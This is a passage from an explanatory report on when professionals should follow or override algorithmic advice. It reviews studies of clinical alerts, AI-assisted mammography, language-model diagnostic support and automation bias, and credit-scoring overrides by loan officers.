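The TREWS figures also show why an override rate alone is a poor measure of clinicians' judgment. Clinicians rejected 62% of the alerts they assessed, about 17,600 in total. Only about 2,200 of those rejections involved patients who had sepsis according to a later analysis of their records, so roughly seven out of eight were right. But those 2,200 were also 29% of the true alerts that clinicians assessed, though some of the patients may not have had sepsis yet when the clinician looked. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss a true alert in the evening or at night, and when the patient lacked the typical symptoms. An alert could be most useful for patients without those symptoms, since a doctor is less likely to spot their sepsis unaided.

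The override rate doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of dismissal, and the break-even condition for overrides doesn't weigh one against the other.

A very high dismissal rate can be a good reason to inspect the alert itself. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes two alerts whose faulty design gave clinicians good reason to dismiss them. One told doctors to check a new patient's home medicines but could appear before the pharmacists had finished their part of the job. The other was meant for staff admitting patients to hospital but also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record.

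A low override rate would not necessarily be better. If clinicians at the Boston hospitals had seen the sepsis alerts and started treatment every time, they would have treated six patients without sepsis for each patient who had it.

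## Do doctors catch wrong diagnostic advice?

A doctor who gets a sepsis alert can examine the patient, but a suggested diagnosis can be harder to check because the doctor may have to work out the diagnosis again. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that this is why AI has helped doctors more with images, where they can look again at the spot the software marked, than with written cases. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, but the strongest evidence of benefit does come from images, particularly in breast screening.

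### One radiologist or two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or a procedure in which software determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure and interim results in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

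The software gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious spots, which the radiologists saw only after a first look without them. They then decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group, the results were:

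| Score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,100 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The AI group needed 46,345 readings, compared with 83,231 in the standard group, a reduction of 44%.

The MASAI researchers showed radiologists the score because they wanted to use automation bias. They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, and a high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer. Some screening programmes might instead hide the score to limit this bias.

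The radiologists still rejected a lot of the advice. The software flagged 490 women as in the top 1% of risk, and the instructions were to recall all of them except obvious false positives. The radiologists recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 would have increased total recalls by 35%. The actual false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

The main question was how many cancers the new procedure would miss. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening that found nothing and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 cases) and 1.76 per 1,000 in the standard group (93 cases).

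This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new procedure is acceptably close to the old one. Given how much reading the software might save, the researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, or about 35 more per 100,000 women at the standard group's rate. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was below 1.20, so the new procedure passed. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University announced the result in *AI support in breast cancer screening* as "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial but may not hold elsewhere.

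With interval cancers counted as misses, sensitivity was clearly higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These figures imply that radiologists found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, so the higher sensitivity comes much more from the roughly 80 extra cancers found at screening than from the 11 fewer interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* puts the largest plausible reduction in interval cancers at 0.70 per 1,000 women, or about 37 cases. Many of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared within two years. Finding them early could save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

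The results may also depend on who reads the scans. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. A breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) pointed out that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine.

### When the software misleads radiologists

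MASAI shows how radiologists did with a good tool, but it wasn't designed to measure how they respond to the tool's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested this by giving radiologists false advice. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, using suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

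| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong | Correct overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The advice was right in 70% of those 40 cases, so only the most experienced group did better than the advice, and only slightly. All three groups did about equally well when the advice was correct. Experience mattered mainly when the advice was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of those cases right.

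These figures probably exaggerate the danger in practice. Nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong, far more than with tools in clinical use, and no patient's health depended on the answer. Choosing the wrong category also doesn't always mean missing a cancer.

Software can also mislead a radiologist by failing to mark a cancer. In an eye-tracking study from the same review, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers that the software missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the software and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually high number of software errors.

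MASAI carried a similar risk, because a single radiologist read most of the scans and knew the software had scored them low. The final interval cancer rate is reassuring about the procedure as a whole, but it doesn't show how often a low score led a radiologist to overlook a visible cancer. Extra cancers found among women with high scores could have offset those misses.

### Wrong answers about written cases

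In 2023, before many doctors were using chatbots, Jabbour and colleagues tested the effect of deliberately biased AI advice. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a standard model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Advice from a biased model, such as one that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by about 11 points. Showing clinicians an explanation of the biased model's answer did not significantly reduce this drop.

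Those models chose from a short list of diagnoses. A language model can discuss any diagnosis and give fluent reasons for it, so its wrong answers may be more persuasive. Qazi and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

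Blinded physicians graded the answers on the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

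A single piece of wrong advice could have a larger effect than the average loss suggests. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the other three were unaffected, the loss in the flawed cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If those who didn't consult it were also unaffected, the loss in the flawed cases among those who did was closer to 40 points.

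In the trial, bad advice still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so the 14-point difference compares good advice with bad advice, not bad advice with none. Clinicians did do worse with the biased models of 2023 than with no advice.

Zwaan and colleagues replied that the drop is the ordinary effect of wrong information. This is a strong objection to the trial's conclusion that automation bias was responsible. Even a physician who trusted ChatGPT exactly as much as it deserved would sometimes follow its wrong advice, and would do worse than a colleague who got only correct advice. To show automation bias, a study would have to find that physicians checked the advice too little, or trusted it more than they would trust the same advice from a person. *Augmentation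 or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

Even if a human expert could have misled the doctor equally well, a patient with the wrong diagnosis is no better off. But if the problem is wrong information, whatever its source, giving doctors a way to check the answer may do more good than teaching them to be suspicious of AI in particular.

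People may not notice whether the advice has helped or harmed their judgment. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 second-year medical students used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise. With the AI, 65 did better and 26 did worse, and the students couldn't tell when it was helping them and when it was harming them.

### Live advice in Kenyan clinics

In a written case, somebody has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include, but in a clinic the quality of the advice is limited by the notes the clinician has typed. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model under those conditions. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship.

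Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the notes in the background as the clinical officer fills them in. A green tick means it has found no problem, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician may ignore. A red alert opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can still keep their original decision. Unlike the suggestions in the mammogram experiment, the tool's advice comes after the clinician has written something.

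*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given about half of the clinicians the tool. Independent physicians graded a sample of the notes without knowing which clinicians had used it. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

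At first, however, clinicians mostly ignored the red alerts. Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red alert unresolved, and ran the tool silently for clinicians without access for comparison. At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups. Penda then made the tool faster, had respected colleagues explain it, coached clinicians individually, and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. In the first month, before the coaching, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small and not statistically significant.

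Two physicians reading the same notes agreed only modestly on whether they contained an error. This disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference than to create one, since the graders didn't know who had the tool. A bigger concern is that they graded the same notes the tool reads, so a clinician who responds to an alert by recording more details may get a better grade without treating the patient any better. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

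A separate randomised trial started at Penda's clinics in April 2025, a few days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomised 103 clinical officers and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the estimated odds of treatment failure were lower in the AI group (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. The adjustment probably made such a difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the other.

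The researchers estimated that the tool could plausibly lead to anywhere from 13 fewer to 1 more treatment failure per 1,000 patients. It may therefore have a worthwhile benefit, but the trial was too small to detect one when 98% of patients got better anyway. Experts again gave higher grades to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with the tool. Yet these clinicians were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or to use antibiotics correctly for patients with a fever.

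An expert panel in the trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them completely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed 195 alerts, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. The panel considered 716 of these responses unjustified. Even if all 195 decisions to fully follow an alert were unjustified, 521 of the other 805 responses (65%) were too.

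This differs sharply from the Vanderbilt study, where reviewers found most of the doctors' responses to the drug alerts they overrode acceptable. In Kenya, clinicians seem to have lost more by failing to act on good advice than by following bad advice, partly because bad advice was rare. But the experts who judged what was justified had time to think and no patients waiting. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, whereas the earlier study included a campaign to get clinicians to act on its alerts.

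*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a 2026 safety review, found that clinicians' revisions fully removed a risk in their original notes in 118 encounters, which was 8% of all encounters and 12% of those in which they changed anything. It also reported an "asymmetric adoption of harmful versus beneficial outputs", so clinicians may be acting on harmful advice as well as leaving good advice unused.

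Some patients do seem to have benefited. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a child's condition she would otherwise have missed: "That child would have just gone home." A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. A benefit like this could easily go unrecorded in a trial that counts treatment failures within two weeks, since a child with a slowly developing illness may still seem fine by then.

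### Would the model do better alone?

Neither Penda study included a group in which the model made the decisions. The best-known comparison of that kind uses written cases. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians complex cases and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. As *Augmentation or erosion?* reports, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

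This result is compatible with the Pakistani trial, because doctors can reject too much good advice in one setting and accept too much bad advice in another. The American physicians hardly improved when they used a model that was much better than they were, while the Pakistani physicians did much worse when the model was wrong. One possible reason is that the Americans had to decide what to ask GPT-4, whereas Qazi and colleagues gave ready-made recommendations to physicians who had taken a course. The Americans may also have stuck with their first idea and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. Goh and colleagues proposed both poor prompting and anchoring as explanations, but their trial didn't test either.

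GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are much stronger. The break-even condition implies that it is now harder for a doctor to improve accuracy by overruling the model, at least on written cases. This is weaker evidence that a model could replace the doctor in a clinic, where somebody has to notice that a child is breathing too fast before the model can take it into account.

In a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited by Medical Economics, teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. That result is an average over many tasks, so it can hide exceptions, such as the endoscopists whom Campagner and colleagues studied.

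In breast screening, a radiologist can add little to cancer detection when both the software and the radiologists are good. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that compared several ways of reading the same women's scans. One radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists did, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Both results met the trial's standard for non-inferiority. The radiologist therefore added about 6% to the number of cancers the software found. Radiologists can also spare healthy women a recall, as those in MASAI did for many of the women with the highest AI scores.

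### Losing the ability to check

Doctors who rely on AI may gradually become worse at working without it, and so worse at noticing its mistakes. Most of the concern comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark possible ones on the screen. The study covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool. It looked only at procedures done without AI, in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after.

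The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before exposure to AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall was still associated with AI exposure after the researchers adjusted for other recorded factors.

The study's design can't firmly establish deskilling, although Medical Economics treats this as a documented case. Nobody randomly assigned endoscopists to use AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the fall. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, for instance if the centres tended to use AI for higher-risk patients and left the others for unassisted procedures. The study also lacked a comparison group of endoscopists who never got the tool, which would have revealed a seasonal change or a wider trend. Even if AI was the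 cause, endoscopists might have kept their skills but paid less attention when it was off, and three months is too short to tell whether the effect lasts.

If the effect is real, its importance depends on how often doctors work without the tool. In two randomised trials from the same review, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points, mostly by finding small ones. Suppose AI raises that share by 9 points when it is on, and relying on it lowers the share by 6 points when it is off. A clinic would then find adenomas in more patients overall if it used AI in more than 40% of procedures, but patients examined without AI would still be worse off than if their doctors had never relied on it. The calculation also leaves out growths that the software misses but a more alert endoscopist would have caught.

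The Kenyan clinics provide some evidence in the other direction. Korom and colleagues report that the share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but stayed at 45–50% among those who couldn't. The clinicians who saw alerts may have learned to practise better medicine, or just to write notes that didn't trigger alerts. Because they still had the tool, we can't tell from these figures how well they would have managed without it. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving clinicians a tool and taking it away at staggered dates, which would test this directly in both Nairobi and the Polish endoscopy centres.

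## Does a loan officer's judgement improve on a credit score?

Lenders approve and refuse many applicants without anyone reading the file, whereas a doctor normally sees the patient whatever the software recommends. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the US. The OCC's *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026), a handbook for its examiners, describes four possible results of automated screening: approval, refusal, a recommendation to approve and a recommendation to refuse. Most applications for unsecured credit end in an automatic approval or refusal. The recommendations go to a member of staff, who decides.

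Mortgages and other loans secured on property usually get some human review, partly because somebody has to consider what the property is worth. Banks automate some small-business lending too, but an officer or a committee typically has to approve a larger commercial loan. The board generally reviews any loan big enough to damage the bank if the borrower defaults.

Loan officers therefore see an unusual selection of cases, which may make it easier for them to improve on the software's advice. Suppose the software would be right in 95% of all applications but in only 70% of those it refers to staff. Under the break-even condition, someone reviewing every application would have to correct the software's errors at 19 times the rate at which they overturn its correct advice. For someone reviewing only the referred cases, the required ratio is about 2.3.

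### Overrides in two directions

Lenders distinguish two kinds of override. In a high-side override, staff refuse an applicant who scored above the threshold, and in a low-side override, they approve one who scored below it. (Higher scores mean lower risk, as with FICO.) The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) recommended measuring each kind as a share of the applicants on that side of the threshold. If 600 of 1,000 applicants score above the threshold and staff refuse 30 of them, the high-side rate is 5%. If staff approve 40 of the 400 who score below it, the low-side rate is 10%.

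The choice of denominator matters because some banks lowered their reported override rate by sending everyone who scored between, say, 190 and 210 to an analyst and leaving those applicants out of the count. If 100 of the 400 low scorers fell in that band and accounted for 30 of the 40 approvals, the bank would report 10 overrides among 300 applicants, or about 3%, instead of 40 among 400, or 10%. The OCC called this inappropriate and told banks to use the top of the band as the threshold.

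The 1997 guidance also sorted overrides by reason. A policy override follows a special rule set by management. An informational override relies on information the model lacks, such as the applicant's large deposits at the bank. An intuitive override relies on a "gut feeling". Banks were to track how each kind performed and phase out any kind they could not show to be effective.

The OCC withdrew this guidance in April 2026, when it issued *Model Risk Management* (2026). The replacement "does not set forth enforceable standards", according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Still, tracking overrides by reason remains standard advice. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* recommends a reason code for every override and warns against vague codes such as "miscellaneous". Similarly, the OCC's 2026 handbook says that many exceptions to lending policy may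 mean that the bank is taking more risk than it wants, or that its policy is too strict. It adds that having no exceptions can also be a bad sign, because a policy may be so vague that nothing counts as breaking it.

### What repayment records leave out

A lender sees repayment only on the loans it makes, a problem known as selective labels. It can check whether the 40 low scorers it approved repaid, but not whether the 30 high scorers it refused would have. Reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have repaid, can't reliably fill that gap.

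Profitable overrides don't by themselves show that loan officers have good judgement. Suppose officers approve 40 of 400 applicants who scored below the threshold, and 4 of the 40 default, a rate of 10%. If the lender breaks even at 12%, the overrides make money. But if the other 360 would also have defaulted at a rate of 10%, the officers chose no better than chance, and the threshold is too high. To credit the officers with good judgement, the lender needs to know how the applicants it refused would have done.

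FICO suggests that a lender with many high-side overrides approve a small portion of those applicants and track how the loans perform. The lender would have to choose that portion at random, since staff would otherwise approve the applicants they doubted least. It would also need many overrides. With 300 such loans, a large lender could easily tell a default rate of 5% (15 defaults) from one of 15% (45 defaults), but with 10 loans the difference would be about one default.

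### A score that helped before anyone saw it

Field experiments can avoid some of these problems. For *The Incentive Effect of IT*, Paravisini and Schoar (2013) worked with BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small unsecured loans to very small businesses. Few of these businesses have accounts a bank could check, so loan officers collect the information themselves. An officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunch and multiplying by the price of a meal. The officer then takes the application to a committee with the branch manager and one or two credit specialists. The committee can approve it, reject it, send the officer back for more information or refer it to a regional manager.

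For four months, committees at eight branches followed one of three procedures in each case, chosen at random and revealed at the start of the discussion. They either never saw a credit score, saw it before they began discussing the case, or made a provisional decision that they could change after seeing the score.

Without a score, committees reached their own decision on 89% of applications. The score raised that share by 4.6 percentage points, which removed about two fifths of the undecided cases, and roughly halved referrals to regional managers. Committees also spent 16% more time per application, with most of the extra time going to applications that already took the longest.

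Most of the gain came before the committees saw the score. Committees that knew a score was coming made provisional decisions on a share of applications 3.9 percentage points higher than committees without one. After they saw the score, the difference had grown to 5.2 points. The estimates are too imprecise for the 75% ratio to mean much, but the committees had no new information about the borrower when they made the provisional decisions, so the score's content can't explain that part of the gain.

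Paravisini and Schoar's explanation is that the score made it easier for committee members to check one another. Only the loan officer knows the borrower, so the officer can get away with a vague assessment. That becomes harder when everyone is about to see a number calculated from the officer's data. The experiment doesn't show exactly what people did differently. Officers may have prepared their case better, or the committee may have been embarrassed to pass an easy application to the boss.

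Neither average loan size nor default changed detectably. The bank benefited mainly by saving managers' time, since a regional manager's basic wage is four to eight times a loan officer's. The experiment shows that a score can make a committee more decisive without making its loans riskier. But the score did not decide alone in any group, so the experiment can't show whether the committee improved on it.

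### More room to depart from the model

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, addressed that question more directly by starting with a model and giving people more freedom to change its output. They studied trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. The 428 suppliers in the experiment subscribed to Credit2B, a platform that used a neural network to score their customers and recommend a credit limit for each. The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers, too many to examine one by one.

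At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers got an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit. They were instructed to use it to apply their expertise and private information. The platform didn't record the slider's position, so the researchers inferred its use from the credit each supplier extended.

Suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommendations but didn't lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases. Over the next two months, the share of their credit that became overdue fell by 13% more than it did for the control group. The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones that used social media.

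We would expect this pattern if private information is what helps. A supplier may know things about an obscure workshop that aren't in any database. In one comment, a supplier recorded that a customer had promised to pay eventually because "you were cool enough to give us 45 day terms from the get-go". Suppliers were also more likely to have written such comments about the customers whose credit they moved furthest from the recommendation.

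Part of the improvement could be regression to the mean. The researchers measured how payments changed after December, and by then the suppliers with the slider had shifted credit towards customers with lower scores. Some of those customers were probably having a bad month and would have improved anyway. But this can't easily explain why results got worse among customers whom several suppliers were competing for, who also received large adjustments.

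In that group, suppliers with the slider had more late payment than the control group. They may have accepted the risk to win business. Total orders rose by 68% more for suppliers with the slider. That is a surprisingly large effect given that total credit didn't change, and the data can't show whether the orders came from the contested customers. If suppliers did accept the risk to win business, some overrides that look like mistakes about credit risk were deliberate.

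The control group also used considerable discretion, so the experiment compares some discretion with more. Across the sample, actual credit differed from the model's recommendation by 62% on average. The researchers did not register the subgroups in advance, and Costello serves on the platform's advisory board.

### Disagreeing at the right time

A third field experiment, *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), did compare all three ways of deciding on loan applications: evaluators alone, an algorithm alone, and the two together. The joint decisions were made with either limited or rich information about the applicant, and with or without the algorithm's reasons. They were better than the decisions made by either alone, by an amount that varied across these four conditions.

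Lu said in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected the algorithm's errors. The algorithm was already very accurate, so following it was usually right, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators were best at correcting errors when the recommendation seemed to contradict the factors the algorithm highlighted, such as a recommended refusal when most of those factors were favourable. Showing the algorithm's reasons hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with it, but it made their overrides more accurate. Wrongful refusals fell without a significant rise in bad loans.

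Contradictions in the reasons an algorithm gives can alert people to its errors, even when they have no private information. But Wang and colleagues found that differences in how people and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement without adding value.

Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators' decisions improved significantly when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. An explanation is probably easier to check when the evaluator has the rest of the file.

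### The lender that brought people back

One Chinese company that lends to small-business owners has tried all three arrangements in turn. Its loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020. An AI system then decided alone until mid-2023, when the company hired experienced officers to make the final decision again. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk. Competition was also pushing it towards new kinds of customer, whom it expected to be harder to judge from data.

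In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,490 loans that 24 of these officers approved in 2024. The AI system uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application to an officer at random. The officer talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, then makes the decision.

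The officers changed a great deal. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved. (This is not a low-side override rate, which would need the number of applicants whom the AI rejected. The company may not keep records of refused applications under China's privacy law.) On average, the officers' terms and the AI's compared as follows:

| | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
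|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term | 17 months | 25 months |
| Profit per loan | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

The officers' decisions earned about 9% more per loan than the researchers estimate the AI's would have, mainly because the officers approved larger loans. Their decisions lowered profit on about 43% of loans. Per 100 yuan of approved credit, the officers earned about 8.1 yuan, while the AI's terms would have earned about 9.5. Whether the officers added value therefore depends on what else the company could have done with the money.

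Larger loans were also unusually safe for this lender. Few borrowers failed to repay the principal, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the company's risk controls and collection methods. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the company may contact a late payer's relatives and business associates. A lender that lost more on its larger loans might get a very different result.

The AI's profit is an estimate. The researchers assumed that borrowers given a smaller credit limit would have borrowed proportionally less and defaulted at the same rate. For loans the AI had rejected, they assumed that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average interest rate. The officers' average advantage is small enough for these assumptions to matter. With the substitute rate for rejected loans, the AI's average interest rate was 16.4%. Using the AI's own recommended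 rates for all loans, which averaged 18.2%, would have raised its estimated profit.

### Soft information and favours

The same study is more informative about when officers do well or badly. Officers had to write down their reasons, and the researchers used a language model to sort them by topic. This table shows how the officers' contribution to profit differed between loans with and without each feature. The figures are in yuan per 100 yuan lent, converted from the reported effects. The average contribution was 0.21.

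| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | 13% | +0.46 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.44 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 |
| Officer discussed the prospects of the business | 14% | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same place | 5% | −1.00 |
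| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | 41% | −0.70 |
| Application came through staff in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 |
| Officer approved it in the busiest hours | 26% | −0.23 |

The positive figures suggest that soft information helps by explaining or adding to what is on file. A lawsuit looks bad in a database, but an officer can find out that it is a payment dispute that should end next month. An officer can also learn that the borrower has a son with little debt who is willing to support the business, which the file doesn't show. However, the officers chose what to write, and may have mentioned family support to justify a loan they already wanted to make.

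Officers contributed less when they shared a borrower's origins. This result is harder to explain away, and favouritism seems the most likely reason for it. The company assigned applications at random, so officers couldn't seek out borrowers from home. If a shared background had mainly helped them judge character, their contribution should have risen, but it fell by more than any kind of soft information raised it.

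Favours did less damage in total than sales pressure, because they affected one loan in 20, while two in five were approved by officers who had fallen behind their colleagues. The company encouraged this rivalry by showing everyone's progress on a large screen in the meeting room. The lender learns nothing about the borrower from an override made to catch up on the day's approvals, even if the officer records a respectable reason.

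In July 2024 the company began to judge officers on both the number of loans they approved and how many of their recent loans defaulted, with equal weight on each. After that, notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains. The losses linked to shared origins and remote areas were no longer statistically significant, but those linked to falling behind colleagues grew. This is a before-and-after comparison, and the company reorganised its departments at around the same time, so the new policy may not fully explain the changes.

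A model can also use soft information if the lender records it in a standard form. The loan officer's role then shifts from making the decision to collecting the data. The Colombian score, for example, included officers' ratings of how well organised a borrower was and how well they knew their business.

### The case for removing the loan officer

The strongest evidence for full automation comes from US car loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020), in *Rise of the Machines*, used an experiment in which a large lender randomly assigned 140,000 applications to either a human underwriter or an automated system. Machine-underwritten loans earned 10.2% more profit each and had a 6.8% lower incidence of default. (The second figure is relative. If 100 of every 1,000 human-underwritten loans had defaulted, the machine's figure would be about 93.)

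Jansen and colleagues found that people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, people's results got much worse, while the software's stayed fairly stable. The gap was also wider near underwriting thresholds where employees had more reason to act against the lender's interests. Chen and colleagues describe one such reason in car lending, where lenders bid against each other for loans and an underwriter who wants to win can set the price too low.

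Older evidence points the same way. *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, a study of a large car-finance company, found that automated scoring appeared to raise profit by roughly $1,000 per loan. About half the gain came from screening out high-risk borrowers and half from offering larger loans to safer ones. Profits also became more similar across dealerships, which suggests that the human judgement replaced by the score had varied widely in quality.

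Well-chosen overrides might still help. The car-loan experiment compared software alone with people alone, so it can't show whether an underwriter who saw the software's decision could have improved on it, as the evaluators in Wang and colleagues' experiment did. Its borrowers also differed from the obscure private firms for which discretion helped in the trade-credit experiment. A car is standard collateral, and a model can be trained on many similar loans. Part of the software's extra profit also came from charging borrowers higher interest rates.

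Still, the results cast doubt on the common idea that lenders should automate easy cases and send difficult ones to staff. A case can be difficult because the file lacks something a phone call would reveal, or because it contains more than a person can weigh. The Chinese loan officers did worst, by 1.47 yuan per 100 lent, when the borrower already had loans from other institutions. Those files are complicated, but mostly because of data the AI had already processed. A thin file from a new business is a much better candidate for human review.

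Despite these results, lenders differ widely in how much they automate (Khoei, 2025). One reason to keep people involved is that conditions can change after a lender has built its model. Review of Finance's *Models behaving badly* gives the example of the pandemic in March 2020, when lenders that relied only on hard data were particularly exposed. A loan officer could see that restaurants had closed, weeks before any of them missed a payment.

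A loan officer may know that restaurants in general are in trouble without knowing which ones will survive, and the officer needs to know that to justify treating two restaurants with the same score differently. When a shock hits everyone, the lender can raise the score threshold, which the OCC described in 1997 as the easiest adjustment. Someone has to watch the model and have the authority to change it, but a loan officer doesn't have to review each application.

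## Why do people follow bad advice and reject good advice?

The mixed results from courts, hospitals and lenders fit a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and people did with the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with the AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or the AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

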